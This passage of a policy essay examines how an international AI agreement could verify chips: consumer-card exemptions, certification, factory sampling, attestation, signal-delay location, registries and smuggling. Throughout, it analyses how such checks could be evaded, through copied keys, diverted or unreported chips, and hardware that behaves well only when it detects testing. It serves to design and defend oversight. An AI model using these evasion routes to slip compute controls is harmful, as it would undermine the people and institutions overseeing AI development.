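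Under Plan A, if production of consumer chips is on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might introduce cap-and-trade, require redesigned chips, or combine the two by capping ordinary chips while allowing unlimited sales of redesigned ones. Under the combined version, Corvane could avoid buying permits by selling 250,000 of its million cards in a redesigned form. Plan A also uses cap-and-trade for computing more generally, and the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the plan.

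Alexander expects production to reach the threshold in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Graphics cards may take longer. The RTX 5090 has about 27% more TPP than the RTX 4090, which was released just over two years earlier, so TPP per card grew by roughly 12% a year. If the number of cards sold fell by 9.1% a year, as Peddie forecasts, total TPP would grow by only about 2% a year. Sales would then slowly approach a threshold set in TPP but fall further below one set in units, so an agreement would have to specify which measure it uses.

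Alexander defends chip regulation more broadly by comparing it to the rules for controlled medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections but most people hardly notice. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory annoyance among American industries to the 95th, and he thinks falling chip prices would soon outweigh any added cost.

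The comparison works well for factories and large data centres. It works less well for consumers, because pharmacies also record each patient's purchase in a database that doctors can consult, and opponents fear a similar record of home computers. Plan A avoids this problem by not registering consumers. Alexander concedes that a temporary tax on consumer hardware would be a real drawback.

### The objection that there is no natural line

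One commenter on Astral Codex Ten disagreed with Alexander, arguing that AI chips differ from enriched uranium because they are "somewhat optimized versions of things billions of consumers already own". Another predicted that manufacturers would design the most capable chip that fell just outside the rules, developers would train on it, and regulators would widen the rules until they covered nearly every computer.

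US experience gives this some support. After the 2023 limits took effect, Nvidia prepared a slower RTX 4090 that would comply with them. PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia* quotes Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits in a way that enabled AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia sold the slower card in China anyway. The later restrictions on the H20 applied to a data-centre chip, so regulators have widened the controls without moving towards ordinary computers. IAPS, which wanted tighter controls on China, still advised keeping the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because it knew of no purely technical definition that designers couldn't get around.

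Defenders replied that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time. One noted that US food regulators tolerate an average of three rodent hairs per 100 grams of apple butter but not four. A critic answered that nobody profits from adding rodent hair, whereas a faster chip is worth more. That is a good objection to the analogy, but a line may still be possible if it has a wide margin, so that a chip just below the limit is much less useful than one above it. For now, the need for fast links and large memories provides some of that margin. But another reader observed that the restrictions on consumer chips would matter only if ordinary hardware became good enough to train dangerous models, and by then the margin might have disappeared.

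Owners also object to losing control of their machines. One reader, who builds home computers from old server parts that get cheaper every year, worried that registration would eventually apply to those parts. The reader objected even more strongly to redesign, because a chip that blocks certain work limits what its owner can do at home. Some people who replied dismissed this as a hobbyist's complaint, and also pointed out that redesign could mean leaving out specialised circuits rather than adding software that watches the user. The difference matters for privacy because a card that blocks only AI training has to inspect its workload to recognise training, which isn't necessary if the card is limited by having less memory.

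The exemption also affects privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would route nearly all AI use through data centres that governments can monitor, and would guarantee deletion of users' data on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives, and that the plan could still work with much more private use and without its ban on new open-weight models. If nearly all AI use did go through such data centres, a gaming card running a downloaded model would be one of the few ways left to use AI privately, which is a reason to keep the exemption that doesn't depend on the number of cards.

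### Terms for an exemption

Price would be a poor way to define exempt hardware. Alexander reassures readers that a device costing less than an H100, which he puts at $40,000, doesn't contain one. But an $8,500 workstation card has half the H100's speed and more memory, and used H100s will get cheaper. One of his readers wanted to exempt anything that runs from an ordinary 120-volt outlet. Such a circuit typically supplies up to 1,800 watts, enough for two RTX 5090s and the rest of a computer. This rule is easy to understand, but it would exempt more computing power every time chips became more efficient.

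An exemption test that combines TPP, memory capacity and chip-to-chip bandwidth would be harder to get around. The workstation card would probably fail because of its memory, while most gaming cards would pass. The exemption should apply to individual cards and end when an owner assembles enough of them to exceed the cluster limit. The café would then have to register, but its customers would not.

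Several bodies would have to do the checking. A laboratory could test each new model before it goes on sale. Inspectors could sample distributors' records, and inspectors visiting data centres could look for consumer cards as well as AI chips. Nobody would need to enter a home unless other evidence pointed to a large cluster there.

The agreement should also name the events that would end or narrow the exemption. One is Plan A's doubling of production, measured in total TPP, and another is a successful training run above an agreed size on consumer cards. A more serious one is academic-grade hardware becoming able to train a dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that an agreement that doesn't rely on trust would then be impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

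The parties would have to set these triggers well below the point of danger. If they took two years to negotiate a new limit, another 90 million cards would be sold to homes and offices at the current rate of sales, all of them exempt under the old limit.

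## Certifying chips as they are made

A laboratory can test a sample of a new chip before it goes on sale, but the parties also need to know that the chips the factory makes later match the sample. Suppose Corvane submits a data-centre chip with a built-in security processor in January and makes 200,000 of them in April. The scheme could certify the design, the April batch or each chip separately, and each type of certificate would prove something different.

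A **design certificate** shows that a chip built exactly to Corvane's plans would meet the standard. The certifier does this work only once, so it can spend months reading the plans and attacking prototypes. The certificate does not show whether the factory followed those plans.

To issue a **batch certificate**, an inspector tests a sample of a month's chips and draws a conclusion about the rest. That conclusion holds only if the factory made them all the same way. If someone altered 50 chips in the middle of the month, a small sample would probably miss them.

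A **unit certificate** covers one chip, identified by its serial number and signing key. Data centre inspectors need unit certificates because they have to judge individual chips. The most revealing test, which strips a chip layer by layer and photographs its circuits, destroys the chip, so it can't be used on chips that will be sold. A unit certificate can confirm that the chip passed its electrical tests, but everything else depends on the design review and the sample chips destroyed in testing.

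### Type approval for cars

The car industry already combines design certificates with checks on production. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a manufacturer submits a new model, or a part such as a headlamp, to the approval authority of one member country. A test laboratory checks samples against a shared technical regulation, and the authority approves the type. Other members that apply the regulation must accept the approval without repeating the tests. The product carries a circled E and a number for the country that approved it.

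Before granting approval, the authority also checks how the manufacturer will make sure its products keep matching the approved type. Its inspectors can return later and take samples from the production line. If another member finds marked products that don't match the type, it notifies the approving authority, which must get the fault corrected. In the meantime, the member that found them can stop sales in its own territory.

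A chip scheme could copy most of this, but the parties would have to decide how much a chip can change before it becomes a new type. Designers often revise the silicon during a product's life, and the firmware far more often. It would make sense to require a new review for revised silicon and to keep a separate list of approved firmware versions.

Type approval failed badly with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Until 2015 the company sold cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only during it. Production checks could not have exposed this, because every car matched the approved type. Similarly, a chip could behave well only when it detected that it was in a laboratory, so certifiers have to read the design and the code as well as test the chip's behaviour.

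Neither the United States nor China has joined the 1958 agreement. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and China runs its own compulsory certification system. Both countries belong to a 1998 agreement that sets common technical regulations but does not require members to accept one another's approvals. Under an AI agreement, they would therefore have to accept each other's approvals of security chips, which they have not agreed to do for headlamps.

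### Mutual recognition of security tests

The nearest equivalent for security products is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and network equipment. A developer lists the security properties it claims, a licensed laboratory checks them, and a national body issues a certificate. Around 30 countries, including the United States, recognise one another's certificates. Members can also jointly write a set of requirements, called a protection profile, for one class of product. The parties to an AI agreement would need a profile for flexHEG's guarantee processor, the chip that checks or restricts what the AI chip does.

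Common Criteria has seven levels of assurance. Since 2014, members have generally had to accept one another's certificates only if they go no higher than level 2, which assumes an attacker with basic skills and equipment, or if they follow a jointly written profile. Some European countries accept higher levels from one another, mainly for smart cards. China and Russia are not members. So rival powers have no existing arrangement for accepting each other's tests of resistance to attacks by a state, which an AI agreement would require.

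Evaluations at the higher levels can also miss flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, showed how to extract secret keys from Infineon's security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. About 80 of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations had missed the flaw over 14 years. It was in a shared software library, so every product that used the affected part of the library had it. If a similar flaw were found in a guarantee processor, its design certificate would no longer give any assurance, and the parties would have to decide what to do about millions of installed chips. They would do better to agree on this in advance.

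### A design that rivals could trust

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect an international body to start with a quick interim standard based on existing technology. For a permanent standard, the parties could review an existing design, create a new design together, or combine parts made by each side.

Reviewing an existing design appears to be the fastest option, but weaknesses survive in commercial chips because their designers are in a hurry and few customers can judge security. A company may also have integrated the security functions so tightly into its own processor that competitors could not copy them. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from an American think tank, designers of commercial chip security do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.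 Under an AI agreement, that attacker could be the chip's owner, backed by a government.

Aarne and Petrie think open-source projects would avoid many of these problems. They mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, which design security hardware, and seL4, the core of an operating system. Such projects have little money, but governments could easily fund them better.

An open design can still contain a hidden back door. The US National Security Agency (NSA) once promoted the Clipper chip, which had an openly acknowledged back door for government officials. Aarne and Petrie worry about subtler weaknesses, and cite long-standing suspicions that the NSA planted them in two encryption standards. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output, and the US standards agency eventually withdrew it. The other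 was DES, a cipher whose internal tables the NSA helped to change in the 1970s without explaining why. Experts had the full specification, but for years they could not tell whether the NSA had strengthened or sabotaged the tables. Around 1990, outside researchers discovered that the tables resisted a powerful attack unusually well. A reviewer therefore needs the reason for each design choice as well as the finished design.

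A joint design would provide those reasons from the start, since engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the others. Aarne and Petrie consider joint design most important for the tamper-resistant enclosure. Reviewers can often prove mathematically that software or a logic circuit matches its specification, but they have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure will resist drilling.

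If the two sides cannot work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side could then forge a record alone, and a third country could trust the device as long as it did not expect the two to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps one side's box inside the other's.

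Duplication also creates a new risk. If one side hid a trigger that made its processor give a wrong answer, it could shut down the other side's chips whenever it chose. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in the related idea of having each side build the security for the other's chips. They think this could work for enclosures, because each side would want to build a box the other could not open. But they reject it for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw might let the builder restrict its rival's computing.

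They conclude that a review of existing work may suit the software and processor logic, while close collaboration may suit the enclosure. This makes technical sense, but it requires the most cooperation on the enclosure, which is the part engineers know least about.

### From the production line to the buyer

Even a perfect design is of little use if the factory doesn't follow it. Aarne and Petrie describe a series of checks for this, mainly on the guarantee processor.

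The first is to lock the production line, so that manufacturing equipment would produce only the approved design unless a representative of the international body authorised a change. In practice this would largely mean controlling the photomasks, the patterned plates from which a factory prints circuits.

Every guarantee processor would then go through automated testing. Chip makers already test for manufacturing faults, but someone other than the manufacturer would run these tests, ideally the international body, several member states, or both.

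Chips from each line would go to randomly chosen test sites, so that an attacker who had corrupted one site could not steer altered chips to it. Assigning each chip separately protects against this much better than assigning chips in batches. With five sites, one of them corrupt, ten altered chips sent as one batch have a one in five chance of reaching the corrupt site. If each chip is assigned separately, the chance that all ten go there falls to (1/5)^10, or about one in ten million.

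The parts would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging. Cameras and resident staff from each bloc would watch the facilities throughout. Workers would undergo background checks, including for links to intelligence agencies.

Once the devices were complete, testers would select some at random, perhaps one in a thousand. They would feed these devices unexpected inputs, try to break into them to see whether they disabled themselves, and compare detailed images of their circuits with the approved design. Imaging is expensive, so they might image only some of the selected devices.

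Finally, each customer would receive a random selection of the finished devices, so an attacker could not buy up a batch he had compromised. Security researchers could also obtain randomly chosen devices to attack.

Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole procedure and paying outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it. They argue that an attacker would have to get past several largely independent layers of protection, and that even an imperfect version would probably make the factory a less attractive target than the finished devices.

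The argument is convincing if the attacker is a criminal or a foreign spy, but weaker if it is the state that hosts the factory. That state might influence the plant's managers, the guards and the nearest test site all at once, in which case the layers would not be independent. At least some testing would therefore have to take place in another bloc. Host states will also worry that foreign inspectors will learn their manufacturing secrets. This may be manageable for guarantee processors, which are simple enough that a dedicated plant could probably make them away from the most advanced production lines.

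### What a sample can catch

The calculation is the same as for the samples of distributors' records. If testers select each device with probability p, n altered devices all escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie label this formula as the probability that *none* of the altered devices is sampled, but it gives the probability that at least one is. Their worked example is still correct. If testers sample one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 altered devices. The chance falls to about 10% for 100 altered devices and 0.1% for a single one.

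The table adds two other rates. It assumes that testing a bad device always reveals the fault.

| Altered devices | 1 in 10,000 sampled | 1 in 1,000 sampled | 1 in 100 sampled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The left-hand column matters because only some of the samples would be imaged. If one sample in ten is imaged, and only imaging can reveal the alteration, the effective sampling rate is one in 10,000. A batch of 1,000 altered devices would then go undetected nine times out of ten.

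Whether these odds are good enough depends on how many altered devices an attacker would need. A thousand H100-class chips training in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would need about 16 years to match today's largest training runs. To match them in a practical time, an attacker would have to alter many thousands of devices, and sampling would almost certainly catch at least one. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, however, a hundred such chips could complete a banned run in about four months. If inspectors sample one device in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that they miss all hundred. A stricter agreement can therefore need a much higher sampling rate than one about frontier models.

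Raising the sampling rate soon becomes expensive. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered chips, testers would need to sample about 3% of output. If testing ruined every sample, a run of a million chips would lose 30,000, worth over $900 million at the H100's price of about $31,000.

No affordable rate protects against an attacker who needs only one device. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected hardware, and that a few would allow some forbidden fine-tuning. Random allocation does not solve this either. If 100 devices had been altered, a buyer who takes 5% of all devices would expect to receive only five of them, too few for a large training run, but would have a 99% chance of getting at least one. Random allocation would also help a state that wanted to spy on its rivals, because it would spread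 the state's altered devices among them.

Testing every device would still miss some threats. The tests compare devices with the approved design, so they would not detect a flaw in the design itself. They would also not detect a copied key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting a chip's private key as the main security problem in having chips report their own location, since anyone who extracts the key can fake the report. A factory worker could copy keys as the chips were made without causing any defect in the chips. The usual defence is for each chip to generate its own key and never release it, and the design review would have to confirm that it does. Sampling at the factory also cannot detect tampering after the sale.

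Testers also cannot sample chips they have never seen. A factory might run an undeclared shift, or report good chips as rejects and sell them. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose registering fabrication plants and some of their equipment, inspecting them at random and verifying that failed devices are destroyed. If a plant processes 1,000 silicon wafers with 60 chips on each, and 45,000 chips receive certificates, inspectors have to account for 15,000 rejects. Overstating the reject rate by two percentage points would hide 1,200 good chips. This would be harder to detect where most of the output is faulty, as with CXMT's new memory chips, so inspectors would need to count the rejects and watch their destruction instead of accepting a reported percentage.

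### The US foundry presumption

The United States already requires factories to check what they produce, but only to determine which chips its export controls cover. The case of Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, showed why these checks were needed. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers that Sophgo ordered as its own products and then diverted to Huawei, according to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found the TSMC-made silicon inside Huawei's AI processors.

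TSMC had little way of knowing what it was making. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it issued its foundry rule in January 2025 that a customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The bureau had previously told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits, and that a customer could order a modest die and have another company package it into a controlled product.

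The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. Its presumption applies to any logic chip that comes from a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or uses non-planar transistors. The foundry or packaging company needs a licence to export such a chip anywhere in the world, unless one of three conditions applies:

- **The designer has approved or authorised status.** The bureau initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as authorised if they let the foundry report their orders to the bureau.
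- **The foundry packages the chip itself** and attests that the number of transistors is below a limit. It must do the packaging outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo.
- **An approved packaging company** gives the same attestation. There are 24 on the list.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports in 2029 or later. The bureau's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028. As of December 2026, the limit is still 30 billion for all chips.

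For more than a year it was unclear whether the foundry rule still applied, because its worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, the export framework that the Commerce Department abandoned in May 2025. In August 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked the bureau to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect, though he believed that TSMC and other foundries had followed it throughout.

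In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept and tightened the foundry presumption. The change took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster, and depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, that designers from China, Russia and other countries of concern, or from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, can no longer rely on transistor counts and now need approved or authorised status. The aim is to stop Chinese-backed companies in South-East Asia from splitting a design into chips that each fall below the limit.

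Authorised status will soon be harder to keep. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval. After that date, applicants can count as authorised for only 180 days.

An international agreement could usefully borrow the presumption that every advanced chip is covered until someone shows otherwise. A chip with a missing document would then stay covered, and a handful of foundries could check a much larger number of designers. But the parties would have to replace the list of trusted companies. The bureau will not list a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, because it expects such companies to come under pressure to give foundries false information. China could make the same argument about Nvidia. A transistor count from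 a laboratory that both sides accept would avoid this dispute, although it would still miss a design divided among several packages.

### Missiles at the factory gate

American and Soviet inspectors once faced a similar problem with missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. It did not ban the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a first stage that looked much like the SS-20's. Soviet workers assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, in a plant that had also assembled the SS-20. Once a missile was inside its launch canister, an observer could not easily tell which type it was.

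From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived beside the plant and watched its gates and perimeter day and night, but they had no right to enter it. Vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile had to stop on their way out, and the inspectors could measure them and look inside. Each year, the inspectors could have up to eight SS-25 canisters opened. They could also examine canisters with CargoScan, an X-ray machine that imaged only part of the missile, enough to identify its type without revealing the whole design. Soviet inspectors had equivalent rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

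CargoScan caused the most trouble. When the treaty came into force, the two governments had not agreed on how it would work, so the inspectors began without it. In March 1990, soon after it was ready, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them. The governments then settled the procedure and the imaging went ahead. Gate inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, but Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START, a later arms-reduction treaty.

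Votkinsk is encouraging for AI chips because the inspectors needed only control of the exits and one measurement that separated permitted missiles from banned ones. They did not need to see how the missiles were made. The best place for a similar checkpoint would be the packaging plant, where the chip, its memory and its security hardware come together. An X-ray there could confirm that a package contained a guarantee processor, but not that the processor's circuits were unaltered, because an alteration might be only nanometres across.

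The number of chips and their small size are greater obstacles. An SS-20 was over 16 metres long, whereas a worker could carry several AI chips out in a bag, so guards would have to search people as well as lorries. If Votkinsk shipped 40 missiles a year (a figure chosen for illustration), inspectors who opened eight canisters would have a 20% chance of finding the only banned missile among them. If they sampled one chip in a thousand, they would have a 0.1% chance of finding a single altered chip. Missing that chip could also matter more, because one altered chip could be enough to steal a model, while one hidden SS-20 would have made little difference to the military balance.

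## Telling certified chips from uncertified ones in use

Suppose Corvane ships a certified data-centre chip to a cloud company in Johor, Malaysia. The chip may run there for five years or change owners twice, and someone will eventually have to account for it. Inspectors could identify it in several ways, but most of these work only if the owner cooperates and the chip responds as designed.

### The key and the signature

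Before a chip ships, it generates a private key that never leaves the silicon, and the certifier signs the matching public key. To check the chip later, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip replies with an attestation containing that number and a fingerprint of its firmware, signed with the private key. The inspector verifies the signature with the public key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass the check by replaying an old answer.

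The exchange takes less than a second and costs almost nothing. The expensive parts are designing the security hardware and guarding the certifier's signing key, since anyone who stole it could make any chip look certified.

A valid answer proves that whatever holds the key is replying now and, if the security hardware is sound, that it runs approved firmware, but not that the reply came from the module in front of the inspector. She could check this by having the operator switch off one eight-chip server and confirming that the eight identities listed for it stop answering. A signature also can't reveal that a key has been copied, because every device that holds the key can give a valid answer.

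If the chip doesn't respond, the inspector learns very little, because the chip may be broken, unplugged or behind a firewall, or may never have had a key.

### The registry entry

The chip's registry entry would list its serial number, public key, certificate, owner and location. Storing this information is easy, but keeping it accurate is harder. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. CNAS (2025) suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security require companies to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled chips, which would supply much of the data.

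A registry entry proves only that somebody reported something, so inspectors have to compare it with other evidence. If two devices respond with the Corvane chip's identity at the same moment, one in Johor and one elsewhere, at least one of them is a copy. Challenging every registered chip at once would make such duplicates easier to find. This method won't expose a copy if the original chip no longer works, so the registry has to cancel the identities of destroyed chips promptly.

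When a registered chip stops responding, inspectors can at least learn from its registry entry what to look for and where it was last seen, but they have no such record for a chip that was never registered.

### Location by signal delay

Trusted servers at known places can estimate where the chip is by sending it a challenge and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so

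maximum distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip's key is nearby, but a slow one could be due to either a smuggled chip or a busy network.

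IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. An unexplained delay of 0.2 milliseconds adds 30 km to the maximum distance. Only a narrow strait separates Johor from Singapore, so the check could not reliably show which of the two the chip was in, though it could show that the chip was not in China.

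The check locates the key rather than the chip itself, so its result is only as reliable as the chip's protection against key theft. It also provides no information about the customer. The Johor company could rent its chip to a forbidden customer without moving it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, end user and end use as separate things to verify.

*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise and co-authors, compares this method with the alternatives. It assesses whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria, and every other method fell short on security.

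CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. This strongly supports using delay checks first, at least for export control, although a simulation can't establish how well the checks would hold up against a government determined to defeat them. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

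Investigators can also track a shipment without relying on the chips themselves. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a tracker follows the chips only until someone finds it or unpacks them.

### Seals, inspections and destruction

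A tamper seal on the server in Johor would show whether anyone had opened it since the last visit. Some IAEA seals contain a loop of optical fibres. Fitting the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and inspectors photograph the pattern so they can recognise a replacement seal. A seal is cheap and works even when the server is off. It does not show what was already inside the server, so the inspector has to check the chips before sealing it.

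Seals are awkward in a working data centre because technicians have to open servers for repairs. Assuming 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip facility needed a repair each year, technicians would break about 5,000 seals a year, or 14 a day. Inspectors would need a repair log to tell seals broken during repairs from suspicious ones. FlexHEG's enclosure avoids some of this work because it wipes the chip's key when someone breaks in, so the chip fails its next attestation.

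An inspector on site can count modules, read serial numbers and see hardware that does not identify itself. If 200 of the 10,000 chips listed at a site were missing, checking 150 entries at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Visits cost more than remote checks, and the operator has to let an outsider near its equipment. But visits are the only method here that can reveal an unregistered chip, if the inspector can enter the room where it is.

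When the Johor company retires its chip, it could wipe the key. This would end the chip's certified identity but leave its arithmetic circuits working, so the scheme would have turned a certified chip into an uncertified one. It is safer to take a final attestation, watch a machine shred the silicon and then close the registry entry.

A chip that no longer works can't produce a final attestation, so inspectors would have to check its serial number and physical features against the record, and a counterfeit might pass. The main cost of destroying a chip is its lost resale value.

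### When a chip gives no answer

A certified chip can prove what it is, but an uncertified chip has no way to prove that it is uncertified, and its owner has no reason to help. Asking every chip to identify itself will therefore find the certified ones and miss the rest. An inspector has to combine each answer, or its absence, with the registry:

| Registry record | Valid answer | No valid answer |
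|---|---|---|
| Chip listed at this site | Probably the certified chip, in its proper place | Broken, switched off, altered or replaced |
| Chip listed at another site | Moved without notice, or a copied key | Moved and silent, or a false label |
| No record | Clerical error, or a problem with the certifier's keys | Uncertified, or outside the scope |

The right-hand column contains both innocent and serious cases, and no remote check can tell them apart. The parties can deal with this in two ways.

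One is to account for every covered unit. Suppose Corvane made 200,000 certified chips. Inspectors confirm that 176,000 are in use, 15,000 are in storage or transit, and 6,000 have gone through the shredder:

200,000 − 176,000 − 15,000 − 6,000 = 3,000 unaccounted for.

Sloppy paperwork could easily cause a gap of 1.5%, but the parties could not dismiss it, because 3,000 chips of this class could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about four days, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. MIRI's draft would prohibit any run above that size.

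The other way is to inspect declared data centres, where the parties could presume that every covered chip is uncertified unless it returns a valid response and matches its registry entry. The operator would then have to explain each chip that does not respond. This works only at sites that inspectors know about, and searching for undeclared sites is a separate problem.

Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill next year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. Someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect, so an owner who blocked the check would lose the use of the chip. Chips without this mechanism would keep working, so the scheme would still need to account for them.

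### How far records can depart from reality

The smuggling of American chips into China gives some idea of how large the gap could be. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner cites, which does not come from CSET's own modelling. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. If the chips were all H100s working together in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, they could match the largest training runs so far in about 13 days. Nobody could do this, because the smuggled chips are a mix of models scattered among many buyers, but the total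 is still large enough to matter.

The total number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Indictments and news investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. To estimate the total, researchers have to guess what share remains hidden. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether that share is 50% or 90%. If the known schemes had involved 50,000 chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 at 50% and 500,000 at 90%.

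AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. A registry based on the buyer's declaration would have listed those chips as being in India.

Investigators can find some diverted chips by checking records kept by parties other than the chips' owners. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company ownership records to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities. An international registry should let investigators check its entries against such records, because an owner who moves a chip illegally is unlikely to update the chip's entry.

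Many buyers of chips smuggled past export controls would have bought the same chips openly if they could, so an alignment agreement that left ordinary purchases legal might create less demand for smuggling. But a government that wanted to break the agreement could give smugglers much more help than a private buyer can.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would require some of these checks on exported American chips, has gone through several versions. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a discussion draft from August of that year, defines a covered product as

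- a chip in entry 3A090 of the US control list, or in the related entry 3A001.z;
- a computer or other product in 4A090 or 4A003.z, the corresponding entries for computers;
- a product in any entry that is substantially similar.

The draft applies only to hardware marketed for AI data centres. An RTX 5090 gaming card needs a licence for export to China but would not need a security mechanism. The definition also relies on the control list, so it misses any chip the list misses. Nvidia's H20 was not covered by 3A090, so it would presumably have been exempt from the tracking requirement too.

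Huizenga's draft lists three mechanisms an exporter could use: periodic audits at the buyer's site, signal-delay checks, or a periodic certificate from a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, confirming that it still controls all the chips. The Commerce Department could accept other mechanisms that locate a chip with "significant confidence". The draft does not require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area, or any location hardware on the chip itself.

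The audits and delay checks match the two methods that CSET found adequate. The company certificate would be hard to reuse in an agreement with China, as would the American-only laboratories in the January 2026 rule.

Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, because it would allow inspections on a predictable schedule. An owner who knows the date can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Random or short-notice visits would prevent this, and the Commerce Department could probably require them under the same wording.

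The bill's deadlines have become longer since it first appeared in May 2025. The original version gave exporters 180 days from enactment to have basic mechanisms in place, while the March version gives them a year. The March version also allows two years instead of one to assess better mechanisms. The Commerce Department would then have up to two more years to require them, but the bill now says it "may" do so rather than "shall". If the March deadlines became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and better ones might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, if at all.

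The March version allows but does not require the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants the record-keeping to be mandatory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. The drafters of the 2025 amendment had not settled the details, and one bracketed note in the text reads, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he spoke privately with Nvidia's representatives, their response was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but it now sells chips with its own location tool, so the Semiconductor Industry Association's doubts about feasibility look weak, at least for basic tracking.

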